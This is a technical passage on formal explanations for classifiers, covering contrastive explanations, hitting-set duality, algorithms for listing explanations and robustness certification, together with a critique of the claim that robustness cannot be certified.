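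Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove a version of this link. They state that letting a given set of k features vary can change the class if and only if an adversarial example exists at l₀ distance k. Strictly, such an example implies only that some set of k features can change the class, which may not be the given set. If a classifier uses feature 1 and ignores feature 2, an adversarial example can change feature 1 alone, but letting only feature 2 vary never changes the class.

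The nearest adversarial example under another norm may change many more features than necessary. Under l∞, the nearest adversarial examples to (1, 1, 1) are just over 1/3 away and change all three features. Changing feature 1 alone can also change the class, but only if x₁ moves by more than 0.5.

### Hitting-set duality

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any element would leave it with nothing from at least one of those sets. For any classifier, input, norm and radius:

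- the explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations;
- the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the explanations.

Recall that a set X is sufficient exactly when freeing all the other features does not allow the class to change.

A sufficient set X must contain a feature from every contrastive explanation. If it contained none from some contrastive explanation Y, the adversarial example for Y would change only features in Y and leave X fixed, so X would not be sufficient. Conversely, any set X that contains a feature from every contrastive explanation must be sufficient. Otherwise, some adversarial example would leave X fixed, and the features it changes would include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with X. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal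 sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

The second statement has a similar proof. A set Y that allows a change must contain a feature from every explanation, because fixing a whole explanation rules out every adversarial example. Conversely, suppose Y contains a feature from every explanation but does not allow a change. Then the features outside Y form a sufficient set, which contains an explanation. Y has no feature from that explanation, which contradicts the assumption.

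At radius 0.45 in the running example, the contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 belongs to both, so {1} is a minimal hitting set. A hitting set without feature 1 must contain both feature 2 and feature 3, so the only other minimal hitting set is {2, 3}. These are the two explanations found earlier. Conversely, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3, so the minimal hitting sets are the contrastive explanations {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

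Huang and Marques-Silva proved the duality for distance-restricted explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, had already proved it for a single input with no distance limit, using Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. Their proof starts from the contradiction between two statements, that the features have the values in v and that the class is not c. A minimal group of feature values that still contradicts the second statement is an explanation. A minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive explanation. By Reiter's theorem, the explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

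This duality applies when the prediction may change to any other class. A user may want to know why the classifier did not return a particular class, such as a different road sign. The sets of features that allow this specific change need not be dual to the explanations, since an explanation rules out all the other classes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest a direct search for this case, which starts with every feature free and fixes them one by one, as long as the desired class remains possible.

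### What one kind of explanation reveals about the other

Even a partial list of contrastive explanations narrows down the possible explanations. If changing one feature alone can change the class, that feature belongs to every explanation, as *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves. In the running example, this applies to feature 1 at radius 0.8. If two contrastive explanations have no feature in common, as with {1} and {2, 3} at radius 1.5, every explanation has at least two features.

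*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. Suppose a feature i is in an explanation X. Because X is minimal, some contrastive explanation shares only i with X. The same reasoning works in the other direction.

By duality, the smallest explanation is the smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, but optimization solvers can often find it in practice. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this method is often more efficient than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

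### When there is no adversarial example

When the classifier is locally robust, there is no contrastive explanation and the only explanation is the empty set. Duality still holds. There are no contrastive explanations to hit, so every set is a hitting set, and the only minimal one is the empty set. Conversely, no set can contain an element of the empty set, so if the empty set is an explanation, there are no contrastive explanations.

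In an example from 2023, Izza and Marques-Silva give the empty set as the contrastive explanation too. This conflicts with the definition, because freeing no features leaves only v, which has class c. A year later, Izza and colleagues correctly state that there is no contrastive explanation.

At the other extreme, some inputs have adversarial examples at every radius. The 2023 paper proves that any classifier of real-valued features that returns more than one class has such inputs, and that they have contrastive explanations however small the radius. In the running example, (1, 2, 2) is such an input, because 4x₁ and x₂ + x₃ both equal 4. Under l₁, l₂ or l∞, even the smallest decrease in x₁ or increase in x₂ or x₃ changes the class. Each feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, so the only explanation consists of all three features.

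### The 2019 result on global explanations

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, NeurIPS 2019) linked explanations to adversarial examples through an earlier duality. Its definitions are independent of any particular input. An absolute explanation of a class is a minimal set of feature values that forces that class for every input with those values, and a counterexample is a minimal set that forces some other class.

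They prove that every absolute explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that the two give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would match both and need two classes at once. The paper illustrates this with rules that predict whether a restaurant customer will wait for a table.

| Forces "will wait" | Forces "will not wait" |
|---|---|
| There are some patrons, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes | It is not a weekend, and the number of patrons is not "some" |
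| It is a weekend, the price is not in the top band, and the wait is not over 60 minutes | The wait is over 60 minutes |
| | The number of patrons is not "some", and the price is in the top band |

Each entry on the left conflicts with each entry on the right. For example, the weekend rule conflicts with the first counterexample over the day, the second over the waiting time and the third over the price.

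Ignatiev and colleagues construct an adversarial example by taking the counterexample nearest to a given input and changing only the features it specifies. They tested this on neural networks that distinguish handwritten fives from sixes in black-and-white images. To keep the lists of explanations and counterexamples short, they let only a chosen patch of pixels vary, 20 for a five and 7 for a six. Each pixel in the patch was an explanation by itself, and each image had a single counterexample, in which every pixel in the patch had the opposite colour. Applying the counterexample to the five produced an image that the network classified as a six. The experiment illustrates the theorem clearly, but the researchers chose the patches because they expected those pixels to decide the class.

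The theorem does not apply to a single input with a radius, for three reasons. An absolute explanation can contain values that the input does not have, so it may not explain that input's class. A counterexample must force another class whatever values the remaining features take, while a contrastive explanation needs only one input that changes the class. Finally, neither of the 2019 definitions limits distance.

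The running example shows the difference. At radius 0.45, {1, 2} is a contrastive explanation because of the adversarial example (0.55, 1.45, 1). A counterexample in the 2019 sense must include x₃ = 1 as well as x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 1.45, because setting x₃ to 0 puts the input back in class 1. Similarly, x₁ = 1 is not an absolute explanation, because x₂ and x₃ can be arbitrarily large. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out this gap in 2023, and their distance-restricted duality closed it.

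### Listing all the explanations

Duality also makes it possible to list every explanation without checking every set of features. The usual method is MARCO, an algorithm that Liffiton and colleagues published in 2016 for analysing inconsistent formulas. It pairs the verifier with a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Here the solver decides which features are fixed and which are free, starting with no conditions. Each round has four steps:

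1. The SAT solver returns a choice of fixed and free features that satisfies all the conditions so far.
2. The verifier checks whether this choice allows an adversarial example within the radius.
3. If it does, the algorithm shrinks the set of free features to a contrastive explanation and reports it. If it does not, the algorithm shrinks the set of fixed features to an explanation and reports that.
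4. The algorithm adds a condition. After a contrastive explanation, at least one of its features must be fixed from then on. After an explanation, at least one of its features must be free.

The algorithm stops when no choice satisfies all the conditions. One possible run on the example at radius 0.45 goes as follows.

| Round | Fixed features | Adversarial example? | Reported set | New condition |
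|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Yes | Contrastive: {1, 3} | Fix 1 or 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Contrastive: {1, 2} | Fix 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 1 | No | Explanation: {1} | Free 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | No | Explanation: {2, 3} | Free 2 or 3 |
| 5 | No choice remains | | | |

In round 1, the algorithm shrinks the free set {1, 2, 3} by trying to fix each feature in turn. Fixing feature 1 rules out every adversarial example, so the algorithm frees it again. Fixing feature 2 still leaves an adversarial example, so feature 2 stays fixed. Fixing feature 3 as well would rule out all the remaining adversarial examples, so the algorithm frees feature 3, which leaves {1, 3}. By round 5, the conditions contradict each other. They require feature 1 to be free, and therefore features 2 and 3 to be fixed, but they also require feature 2 or 3 to be free.

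The final list is complete. If it lacked some explanation X, fixing exactly the features in X would satisfy every condition from a contrastive explanation, because X contains a feature from each one. It would also satisfy every condition from a reported explanation, because X is minimal and so cannot contain all of another explanation. The SAT solver could then still return that choice of features, so the list would not be final. The same argument, with free and fixed features exchanged, shows that no contrastive explanation is missing.

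The method saves little on three features. The run above takes 12 verifier queries, six of them distinct, and there are only eight sets. It can save far more on larger problems, since a contrastive explanation containing only one feature excludes half of all the sets. The method needs a verifier that always reaches an answer, because an inconclusive query leaves it unclear which kind of set to look for.

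In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to list every explanation of both kinds. They did this for every decision in six datasets, using boosted trees and no distance limit. The table gives averages per decision.

| Dataset | Explanations | Contrastive explanations | Solver queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
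| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
| Spam email | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

Listing every explanation was feasible for these models, but a single explanation of a German credit decision is only one of about 59. In the worst case, the number of explanations grows exponentially with the number of features.

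### What a list adds

A bank might want to know whether an applicant's age occurs in any explanation of a decision. Finding one explanation without age doesn't rule this out, since another may contain it. A feature belongs to some explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation, so finding age in one explanation of either kind is enough to confirm it. To rule age out, the bank needs a complete list of the explanations of one kind.

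Even if a sensitive feature occurs in no explanation, the classifier may still use it. At radius 0.8 in the running example, feature 2 occurs in no explanation of either kind, but it still affects the class of some inputs within that radius. For example, raising only the second feature of (0.51, 1, 1) to 1.5 moves the input from class 1 to class 0. Feature 2 is missing from the explanations because changing feature 1 alone can change the class, and fixing feature 1 rules out every adversarial example.

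Partial lists can still show what a classifier has learned. In another experiment from 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real six, many pixels near the edge of the image were contrastive explanations by themselves, so changing one such pixel could make the classifier label the image as fake. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edge, and the classifier had evidently learned to rely on this flaw.

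They also compared the pixels in contrastive explanations with those that SHAP, a widely used heuristic tool, scores as most important. For each of 100 images, they took the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, about 60 on average, and the same number of top-scoring pixels from SHAP. The two sets shared about 40 percent of their pixels, whereas two random sets of 60 pixels from a 784-pixel image would share about 8 percent. SHAP's scores therefore partly agree with the formal explanations.

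### Computing contrastive explanations for neural networks

Round 1 above uses Huang and Marques-Silva's method for contrastive explanations. The method first queries the verifier to check that an adversarial example exists, then tries to fix each feature once, with one query per feature.

Testing whether a contrastive set is minimal can take fewer solver queries than testing whether an explanation is minimal. If the solver accepts "or" conditions, one query can check whether any adversarial example changes only features in the set and leaves at least one of them unchanged. The set is minimal if no such example exists. A single query like this doesn't work for an explanation, because showing that each of its features is needed can take a different adversarial example for each.

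Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) developed SwiftCXp, a faster algorithm for networks with many inputs. It starts from the adversarial example that the first query returns. The features changed in that example contain a contrastive explanation, so the algorithm can immediately fix all the others. This left 49 to 72 percent of the pixels to examine on networks for handwritten digits, but 99 percent on networks for traffic signs, where it hardly helped.

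The algorithm then orders the remaining features and uses binary search to find the shortest initial run that allows a change of class when free. The last feature in that run must belong to the explanation, and the algorithm discards the features after it. In the running example at radius 0.45, freeing feature 1 does not allow a change of class but freeing features 1 and 2 does, so feature 2 belongs to the explanation and feature 3 is discarded. Freeing feature 2 alone does not allow a change either, so feature 1 also belongs, which gives {1, 2}. Binary search takes roughly k log m queries for an explanation with k of the m features.

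SwiftCXp runs many of these queries in parallel. Towards the end, it switches to a test in which each process tries fixing one of the remaining features. If every attempt rules out all adversarial examples, all those features belong to the explanation, and the algorithm adds them all at once. Otherwise, it fixes one feature that is not needed and continues.

Izza and Marques-Silva compared SwiftCXp, running 30 processes, with an ordinary binary search that made one query at a time. Both used the same complete verifier with a limit of four hours per image, and SwiftCXp finished every test.

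| Network | l∞ radius | Timeouts, binary search | Mean seconds, binary search | Mean seconds, SwiftCXp | Mean size, SwiftCXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, dense | 0.15 | 100% | None finished | 68.4 | 216 |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 100% | None finished | 17.9 | 130 |
| Digits, dense | 0.08 | 20% | 610.7 | 588.1 | 186 |
| Digits, small dense | 0.08 | 35% | 75.1 | 91.3 | 66 |
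| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 100% | None finished | 932.8 | 572 |

SwiftCXp's clear advantage over binary search is that it finishes on more images. Their average times on the two dense digit networks are close, and binary search is faster on the smaller one. However, the binary search averages evidently leave out runs that timed out, since the slowest recorded time there is 633 seconds. SwiftCXp also had far more processors. Binary search was not a strong baseline either, since it averaged 1,235 queries on the larger network, more than the 784 needed to test each pixel once.

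These explanations are large for contrastive ones. On the convolutional digit network, an average of 572 of the 784 pixels must be free to vary before the class can change. Each pixel can change by at most 0.15, so many must change together. Without a distance limit, many contrastive explanations of the boosted trees contained only one feature.

The same work used MARCO to list 100 contrastive explanations per image for two of the networks. This took an average of 253 seconds for traffic signs and 7,133 seconds, about two hours, for digits. Izza and Marques-Silva then scored each pixel by the share of the listed explanations that contain it. The 100 explanations for one speed-limit sign overlapped heavily, with about 59 pixels each but only 160 distinct pixels in total. The scores may depend on which 100 explanations the algorithm finds first.

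The paper proposes two methods for finding the smallest contrastive explanation. One translates the classifier into logical constraints and uses an optimization solver to find an input within the given radius of the original input v that belongs to a different class and changes as few features as possible. The printed formula requires the original class instead of a different one, which must be a mistake, because v itself would then be the best solution.

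The second method needs only a verifier and a solver for hitting sets. It keeps a list of explanations, computes a smallest hitting set of that list, and checks whether freeing the features in this set allows an adversarial example. If not, the features outside the set contain a new explanation, which the method adds to the list. In the running example at radius 0.45, the list starts empty, so the first hitting set is also empty and freeing it allows no change. Suppose the method then adds {1}. The next hitting set is {1}, which still allows no change, so the method adds {2, 3}. A smallest hitting set of {1} and {2, 3} is {1, 2}, and freeing it does allow a change. No contrastive explanation can be smaller, because each one must hit every explanation on the list.

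## How the guarantee differs from a robustness certificate

A robustness certificate proves that the classifier is locally robust at v, so it covers every input within the radius. A distance-restricted explanation covers only those inputs that also agree with v on the fixed features, so its guarantee is weaker. In the three-feature example with an l∞ radius of 0.45, the allowed inputs form a cube around (1, 1, 1) with sides of 0.9. No certificate exists, because it would have to cover the whole cube, and (0.55, 1.45, 1.45) is in class 0. The explanation {1} covers only the slice of the cube where x₁ is exactly 1.

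An explanation therefore protects the decision from an attacker who controls only the free features, but not from one who can alter the fixed features. Every adversarial example within the radius changes at least one fixed feature. Suppose a bank verifies an applicant's income but relies on the applicant for everything else. If income alone is an explanation, no misstatement of the other features within the radius can change the decision.

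Neither guarantee means the predicted class is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate shows only that it remains wrong for all nearby inputs. An explanation of a wrong decision likewise shows which features are enough to keep it wrong.

### The empty explanation as a certificate

When the classifier is locally robust at v, the explanation is the empty set, so no features are held fixed and the two guarantees are the same. An explanation at a given radius can include features only if an adversarial example exists within that radius.

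Boumazouza and colleagues average explanation sizes only over inputs where the network is not robust. These inputs may not be typical, and a different radius would select different ones.

Brau and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks a radius the user chose, from certification, which returns a safe radius for each input. A complete verifier can also find a safe radius by repeatedly halving the range that must contain the largest one. A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes, gives a safe radius with much less computation.

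In the running example, class 1 requires the gap 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ to be at least zero, and at (1, 1, 1) the gap is 2. If every feature can change by up to ε, the gap can shrink by at most 4ε + ε + ε = 6ε, so the class is safe up to a radius of 2/6, or 1/3. Fixing a feature removes its term from the sum, so if feature 1 is fixed, the gap can shrink by at most 2ε and the class is safe up to a radius of 1. These are the limits found earlier for the empty set and for {1}.

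Multiplying the bounds of a neural network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but for ordinary networks the product is usually far too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to keep each layer's bound small, so that a certificate takes no more computation than a single run of the network.

### The argument that nobody can certify robustness

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva argue that certification is impossible in principle. Their argument has six steps.

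1. A classifier of real-valued features that is not constant gives some input a one class and some input b another.
2. Somewhere on the straight line from a to b the class changes. At that point, z, inputs of both classes are arbitrarily close.
3. The classifier is therefore not locally robust at z, however small the radius.
4. Global robustness means that any two inputs within ε of each other have the same class. The neighbourhood of z violates this for every ε, so no such classifier is globally robust.
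5. Certified robustness is the same property as global robustness, so no one can certify it.
6. In practice, researchers test robustness on a sample of inputs. If the sample misses points like z, they wrongly declare the classifier robust. If it includes one, the test fails.

They conclude that current efforts to deliver robustness are "misguided", and that robustness tools are better used for computing explanations.

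The paper's example is a classifier with one feature, trained on five points. It returns class 0 for the training inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and class 1 for 0.7 and 1. The boundary between the classes is at about 0.6946. A test on the training data would find the classifier robust at any radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. But the classifier is not robust at any radius at the boundary itself.

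Izza and Marques-Silva also tested 13 binarized neural networks, a type that suits logical solvers because its weights and activations take very few values. Eight of the networks classify handwritten digits and five classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They encoded two copies of each network and used a solver to search for two nearby inputs that the copies put in different classes. The inputs could differ in one feature under l₀, or in every feature by one step of the network's input scale under l∞. The solver found a pair for all 13 networks under both norms, taking between 0.13 and 158 seconds on a laptop.

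The outcome was certain in advance, because changing one feature at a time can turn an input of one class into an input of another, and the class must change at some step. The same reasoning applies to moving all the features one level at a time. Izza and Marques-Silva acknowledge that such pairs were to be expected. The experiment shows that a solver can find the pairs quickly, but the experiment can't distinguish fragile networks from robust ones, since every non-constant network would fail the test. The solver could also choose any pixel values, so the pairs need not resemble digits or photographs.

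### Where the argument breaks down

The first four steps are sound. The proof that global robustness fails doesn't need a boundary point. If we divide the line from a to b into steps shorter than ε, two neighbouring points must have different classes.

The argument's first problem is that it equates certified robustness with global robustness. Izza and Marques-Silva take their definition of certified robustness from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee that its prediction is "constant within some set around x". That set may differ between inputs, and it may shrink as inputs approach the decision boundary. Izza and Marques-Silva formalize the definition with a formula that uses one radius ε for all inputs, which is a much stronger requirement.

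Cohen and colleagues illustrate their meaning with a linear classifier, which they call "already certifiable" because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its boundary. The one-feature classifier is an example, with a certified radius of about 0.695 at input 0, 0.305 at input 1 and 0.005 at input 0.7. All three radii are correct, even though no single positive radius is correct for every input.

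Izza and Marques-Silva have a point about inputs exactly on the boundary. Brau and colleagues define a certifiable classifier as one for which some program returns a radius above zero for a given input. Taken literally, this is a condition that no non-constant classifier on real inputs can meet at every input, and their formula returns zero when the two highest scores are equal. For a linear classifier the boundary has no volume, so a randomly chosen real-valued input almost never lies on it.

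An attacker can still search for an input that produces a tie. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an existing certifier accepted any input whose class scores were all equal, whatever the radius. They found such inputs with a standard search on networks that classify digits, clothing and photographs. The cause was a programming error, but it shows that ties should be handled explicitly.

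The existence of non-robust points also does not imply that local tests fail. Izza and Marques-Silva write that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". This is true of a classifier declared robust at every input, but a verifier's result covers only one input and one radius, so a non-robust point elsewhere does not affect it. Tobler and colleagues give the same fact, that no useful classifier is robust everywhere, as the reason to certify individual outputs.

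The paper's own recommendation depends on these individual results, since explanations built from proofs of local robustness at a single input would be worthless if the proofs were. When an explanation is empty, meaning it fixes no features, the proof that it is valid is also the proof of local robustness at that input.

### What a sample of test inputs can establish

Izza and Marques-Silva make a stronger argument against sampling. Suppose a laboratory proves a network robust at 950 of 1,000 test images. It has no proof for the next image the network will see. If new images come from the same source as the test images, the laboratory can expect about 95 percent of the decisions to be robust, but it can't tell which ones. Izza and Marques-Silva add that researchers have to infer the distribution of future inputs from a negligible fraction of the possible ones, and that an improbable input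 can still occur.

Certifying each new input as it arrives meets this objection. This is fast with Lipschitz bounds, because the slow computation happens only once, after training. Tobler and colleagues need about 8 milliseconds per output, regardless of network size. The user then knows for every decision whether the guarantee holds, and the percentage on the test set is only an estimate of how often it will.

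Certificates can also fail because of faulty software. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit-recognition network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This hardly affects the true Lipschitz bounds, but an error in the existing certifier made it compute far smaller bounds. The certifier then reported that 98.42 percent of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an l₂ radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

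They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code certifies only robust outputs, apart from some remaining issues with rounding. On a network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74 percent of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76 percent for the unproved certifier. Verifier errors can also make explanations wrong, since a single wrong result can free a feature that should have stayed fixed.

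### Classifiers that abstain near the boundary

A classifier can be globally robust if it is allowed to abstain. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output, ⊥, for abstaining, and call a classifier globally robust at ε if any two inputs within ε of each other have the same class or at least one of them receives ⊥. *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, describes the result as a margin between the classes instead of an infinitely thin boundary.

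The network decides when to abstain using an upper bound on how fast each logit can change. Within the chosen radius, this bound limits how far the current class's logit can fall and how far its rivals' logits can rise. If a rival would catch up when these changes are as large as the bound allows, the network outputs ⊥. Otherwise, the original network is locally robust at that input.

Abstaining wherever this test fails at radius ε/2 gives global robustness at ε. Suppose two inputs within ε of each other both receive an answer. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the original network must give the midpoint the same class as each input. The two inputs therefore have the same class.

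In the one-feature example, global robustness at 0.1 requires the classifier to abstain within 0.05 of the boundary, from about 0.645 to 0.745. The training input 0.7 then gets no answer. A classifier that always abstained would also meet the definition, so the useful measure is how many inputs a network both classifies correctly and certifies. Leino and colleagues report these figures for radii under l₂:

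| Dataset | Radius | Correct, ordinary training | Correct, robust training | Correct and certified, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.14 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 0.14 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

Izza and Marques-Silva cite this work and accurately describe it as a move from checking robustness after training to training for it. But the work also means that their impossibility result applies only to classifiers that must always answer. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) handles the decision boundary differently. It requires stable predictions only for inputs classified with at least a certain confidence, and it searches for the lowest confidence at which this holds.

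The argument still establishes a limit on how much anyone can certify. No classifier that always answers is robust at one fixed radius for every input, and proofs for test inputs do not transfer to new ones. Real data can impose a further limit. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that requiring robustness raises the Bayes error, the share of inputs that even the best possible classifier gets wrong because the classes overlap. The increase depends on the data and the radius, and better training cannot remove it.

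### What the boundary means for explanations

If a classifier were globally robust at some radius, every explanation at that radius would be empty. The decision boundary prevents this, because inputs on it have non-empty explanations however small the radius.

An abstaining network roughly separates the inputs with empty explanations from the rest. If it answers at v, the original network is locally robust there, so the explanation of its decision at the radius of the test is empty. Non-empty explanations at that radius can occur only where the abstaining network abstains. There they could show a user which features would have to stay fixed for the decision to be safe. Some inputs where it abstains will also have empty explanations, because its bounds are conservative and it sometimes abstains where the original network is robust.

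### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Lipschitz bounds require a suitably built network, and verifiers scale poorly to large ones. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a different classifier. This smoothed classifier, g, can be built from any base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every feature of x.

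Cohen and colleagues prove that if f returns class c with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g returns c for every input within an l₂ distance of less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, the radius grows to about 1.16.

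In the proof for two classes, the worst base classifier with a given p_A, for a given change δ to the input, is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, moving the input by δ lowers the probability of c to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B is 1 − p_A.

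No one can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most probable class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns a class and a radius, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that g is not robust within that radius.

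This small chance of error comes only from the random noise. If the estimated bound is correct, no adversarial example for g exists within the radius, not even a rare one, whereas the precision of an anchor allows a certain share of exceptions. The noise is centred on the input in question, and the theorem makes no assumption about how inputs are distributed, so Izza and Marques-Silva are mistaken to group this method with those that assume a particular input distribution.

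On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues classified 49 percent of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1 and 12 percent at radius 3. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each, on a scale from 0 to 255. Each certificate took 110 seconds. Leino and colleagues compared running times on the CIFAR-10 test set. Smoothing took about ten hours and their own Lipschitz method took 0.4 seconds, but smoothing certified more images.

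Recent work tries to reduce the computation that randomized smoothing requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) identifies two main limits of the method: it needs many samples, and the base network must be trained on noisy inputs. Without that training, the network classifies noisy inputs poorly and the certified radii are small. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text from images, by adding a step that sorts their answers into classes. It reduces the number of samples by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

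Some of the savings in computation come from a weaker guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the class probabilities under noise, then calibrates its predictions so that the resulting radii are correct with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers low-compute substitutes for smoothing certificates, but their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs but not necessarily for each one. The objection about input distributions does apply here, because an average over past inputs is informative only if future inputs resemble them.

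### Smoothing applied to explanations

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses smoothing to certify explanations, but of a different type: attribution maps, which score each pixel by its importance to the decision. It treats the map as a segmentation of the image, in which every pixel has a label, and certifies for each pixel that the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. This shows that the map is stable, but not that fixing the highlighted pixels would keep the class unchanged.

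Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, observe that earlier guarantees of this kind relied on heavily smoothed classifiers and were often too conservative to be useful. They propose "soft stability", a probabilistic guarantee that they can estimate by sampling for any model and attribution method. They find that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than heavy smoothing. A probabilistic guarantee still allows adversarial examples, which a sufficient set must exclude.

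A result by Cohen and colleagues suggests why smoothing is hard to use for sufficient sets. They prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified if nothing is known about f except the class probabilities at x. For any change δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same probabilities but its smoothed version g changes class, even if δ alters only the free features. Fixing features therefore does not extend the radius that the standard certificate can guarantee. At a radius below R, the explanation is empty. Above R, those probabilities are not enough to prove that any set is sufficient except the set of all features.

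One could instead add noise only to the free features. The theorem then guarantees that changes to those features within R do not change the smoothed class. But each choice of fixed features now defines a different smoothed classifier, and a sufficient set may stop being sufficient when more features are added to it. Suppose f returns c everywhere except on a line through v, where it returns c only at v. With noise in every feature, the noisy copies almost never land on that line, so g returns c and no feature needs fixing. If the fixed features confine the noise to the line, the copies almost never receive class c. So the earlier test for minimality, which removes one feature at a time, would no longer be valid.

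## Computing an explanation with a robustness verifier

A verifier can determine whether a given set of features is sufficient. An image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels, so an algorithm has to find an explanation by checking very few of them. The simplest algorithm queries the verifier once per feature, which works because a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added.

### What the verifier must provide

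Huang and Marques-Silva show that any robustness tool can compute explanations, for neural networks or any other classifier, if it meets three requirements:

- It accepts constraints of the form xᵢ = vᵢ, so that the user can fix chosen features.
- Every adversarial example it reports is real.
- If an adversarial example exists, the tool finds one.

Most verifiers meet the first requirement without modification. Under l∞, fixing a feature gives the box of allowed inputs zero width in that dimension.

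The other two requirements protect different properties of the explanation. A false adversarial example makes the algorithm fix a feature unnecessarily, so the explanation may be too large but is still sufficient. A missed adversarial example is worse, because the algorithm may then free a feature that should have stayed fixed, leaving the explanation insufficient. An attack program can't replace a verifier because it can miss adversarial examples.

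### The deletion algorithm

The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time.

```
S ← all features
for each feature i, in the chosen traversal order:
    query the verifier with the features in S except i fixed
    if it proves that no adversarial example exists within ε:
        remove i from S
return S
```

Researchers have used the same procedure since at least 1991, when Chinneck and Dravnieks applied it to linear programs with contradictory constraints.

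The set S is sufficient at every step. This is true at the start, when all features are fixed, and the algorithm removes a feature only after the verifier has proved that the remaining set is sufficient.

The final set is also minimal, because removing any feature j from it would make it insufficient. When the algorithm tried to free j, the verifier found an adversarial example that left every other feature then in S unchanged. The algorithm only removes features from S, so those unchanged features include every feature in the final set except j. The same example therefore shows that the final set without j is not sufficient.

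The proof also yields one adversarial example for each feature in the explanation. *VeriX* returns them along with the explanation as counterfactuals, which takes no extra computation.

The next table traces the algorithm on the three-feature example for two traversal orders, with input (1, 1, 1) and an l∞ radius of 0.45.

| Order | Feature tried | Features fixed in the query | Adversarial example | Outcome |
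|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 | None | Free 1 |
| | 2 | 3 | (0.55, 1.45, 1) | Keep 2 |
| | 3 | 2 | (0.55, 1, 1.45) | Keep 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | None | Free 3 |
| | 2 | 1 | None | Free 2 |
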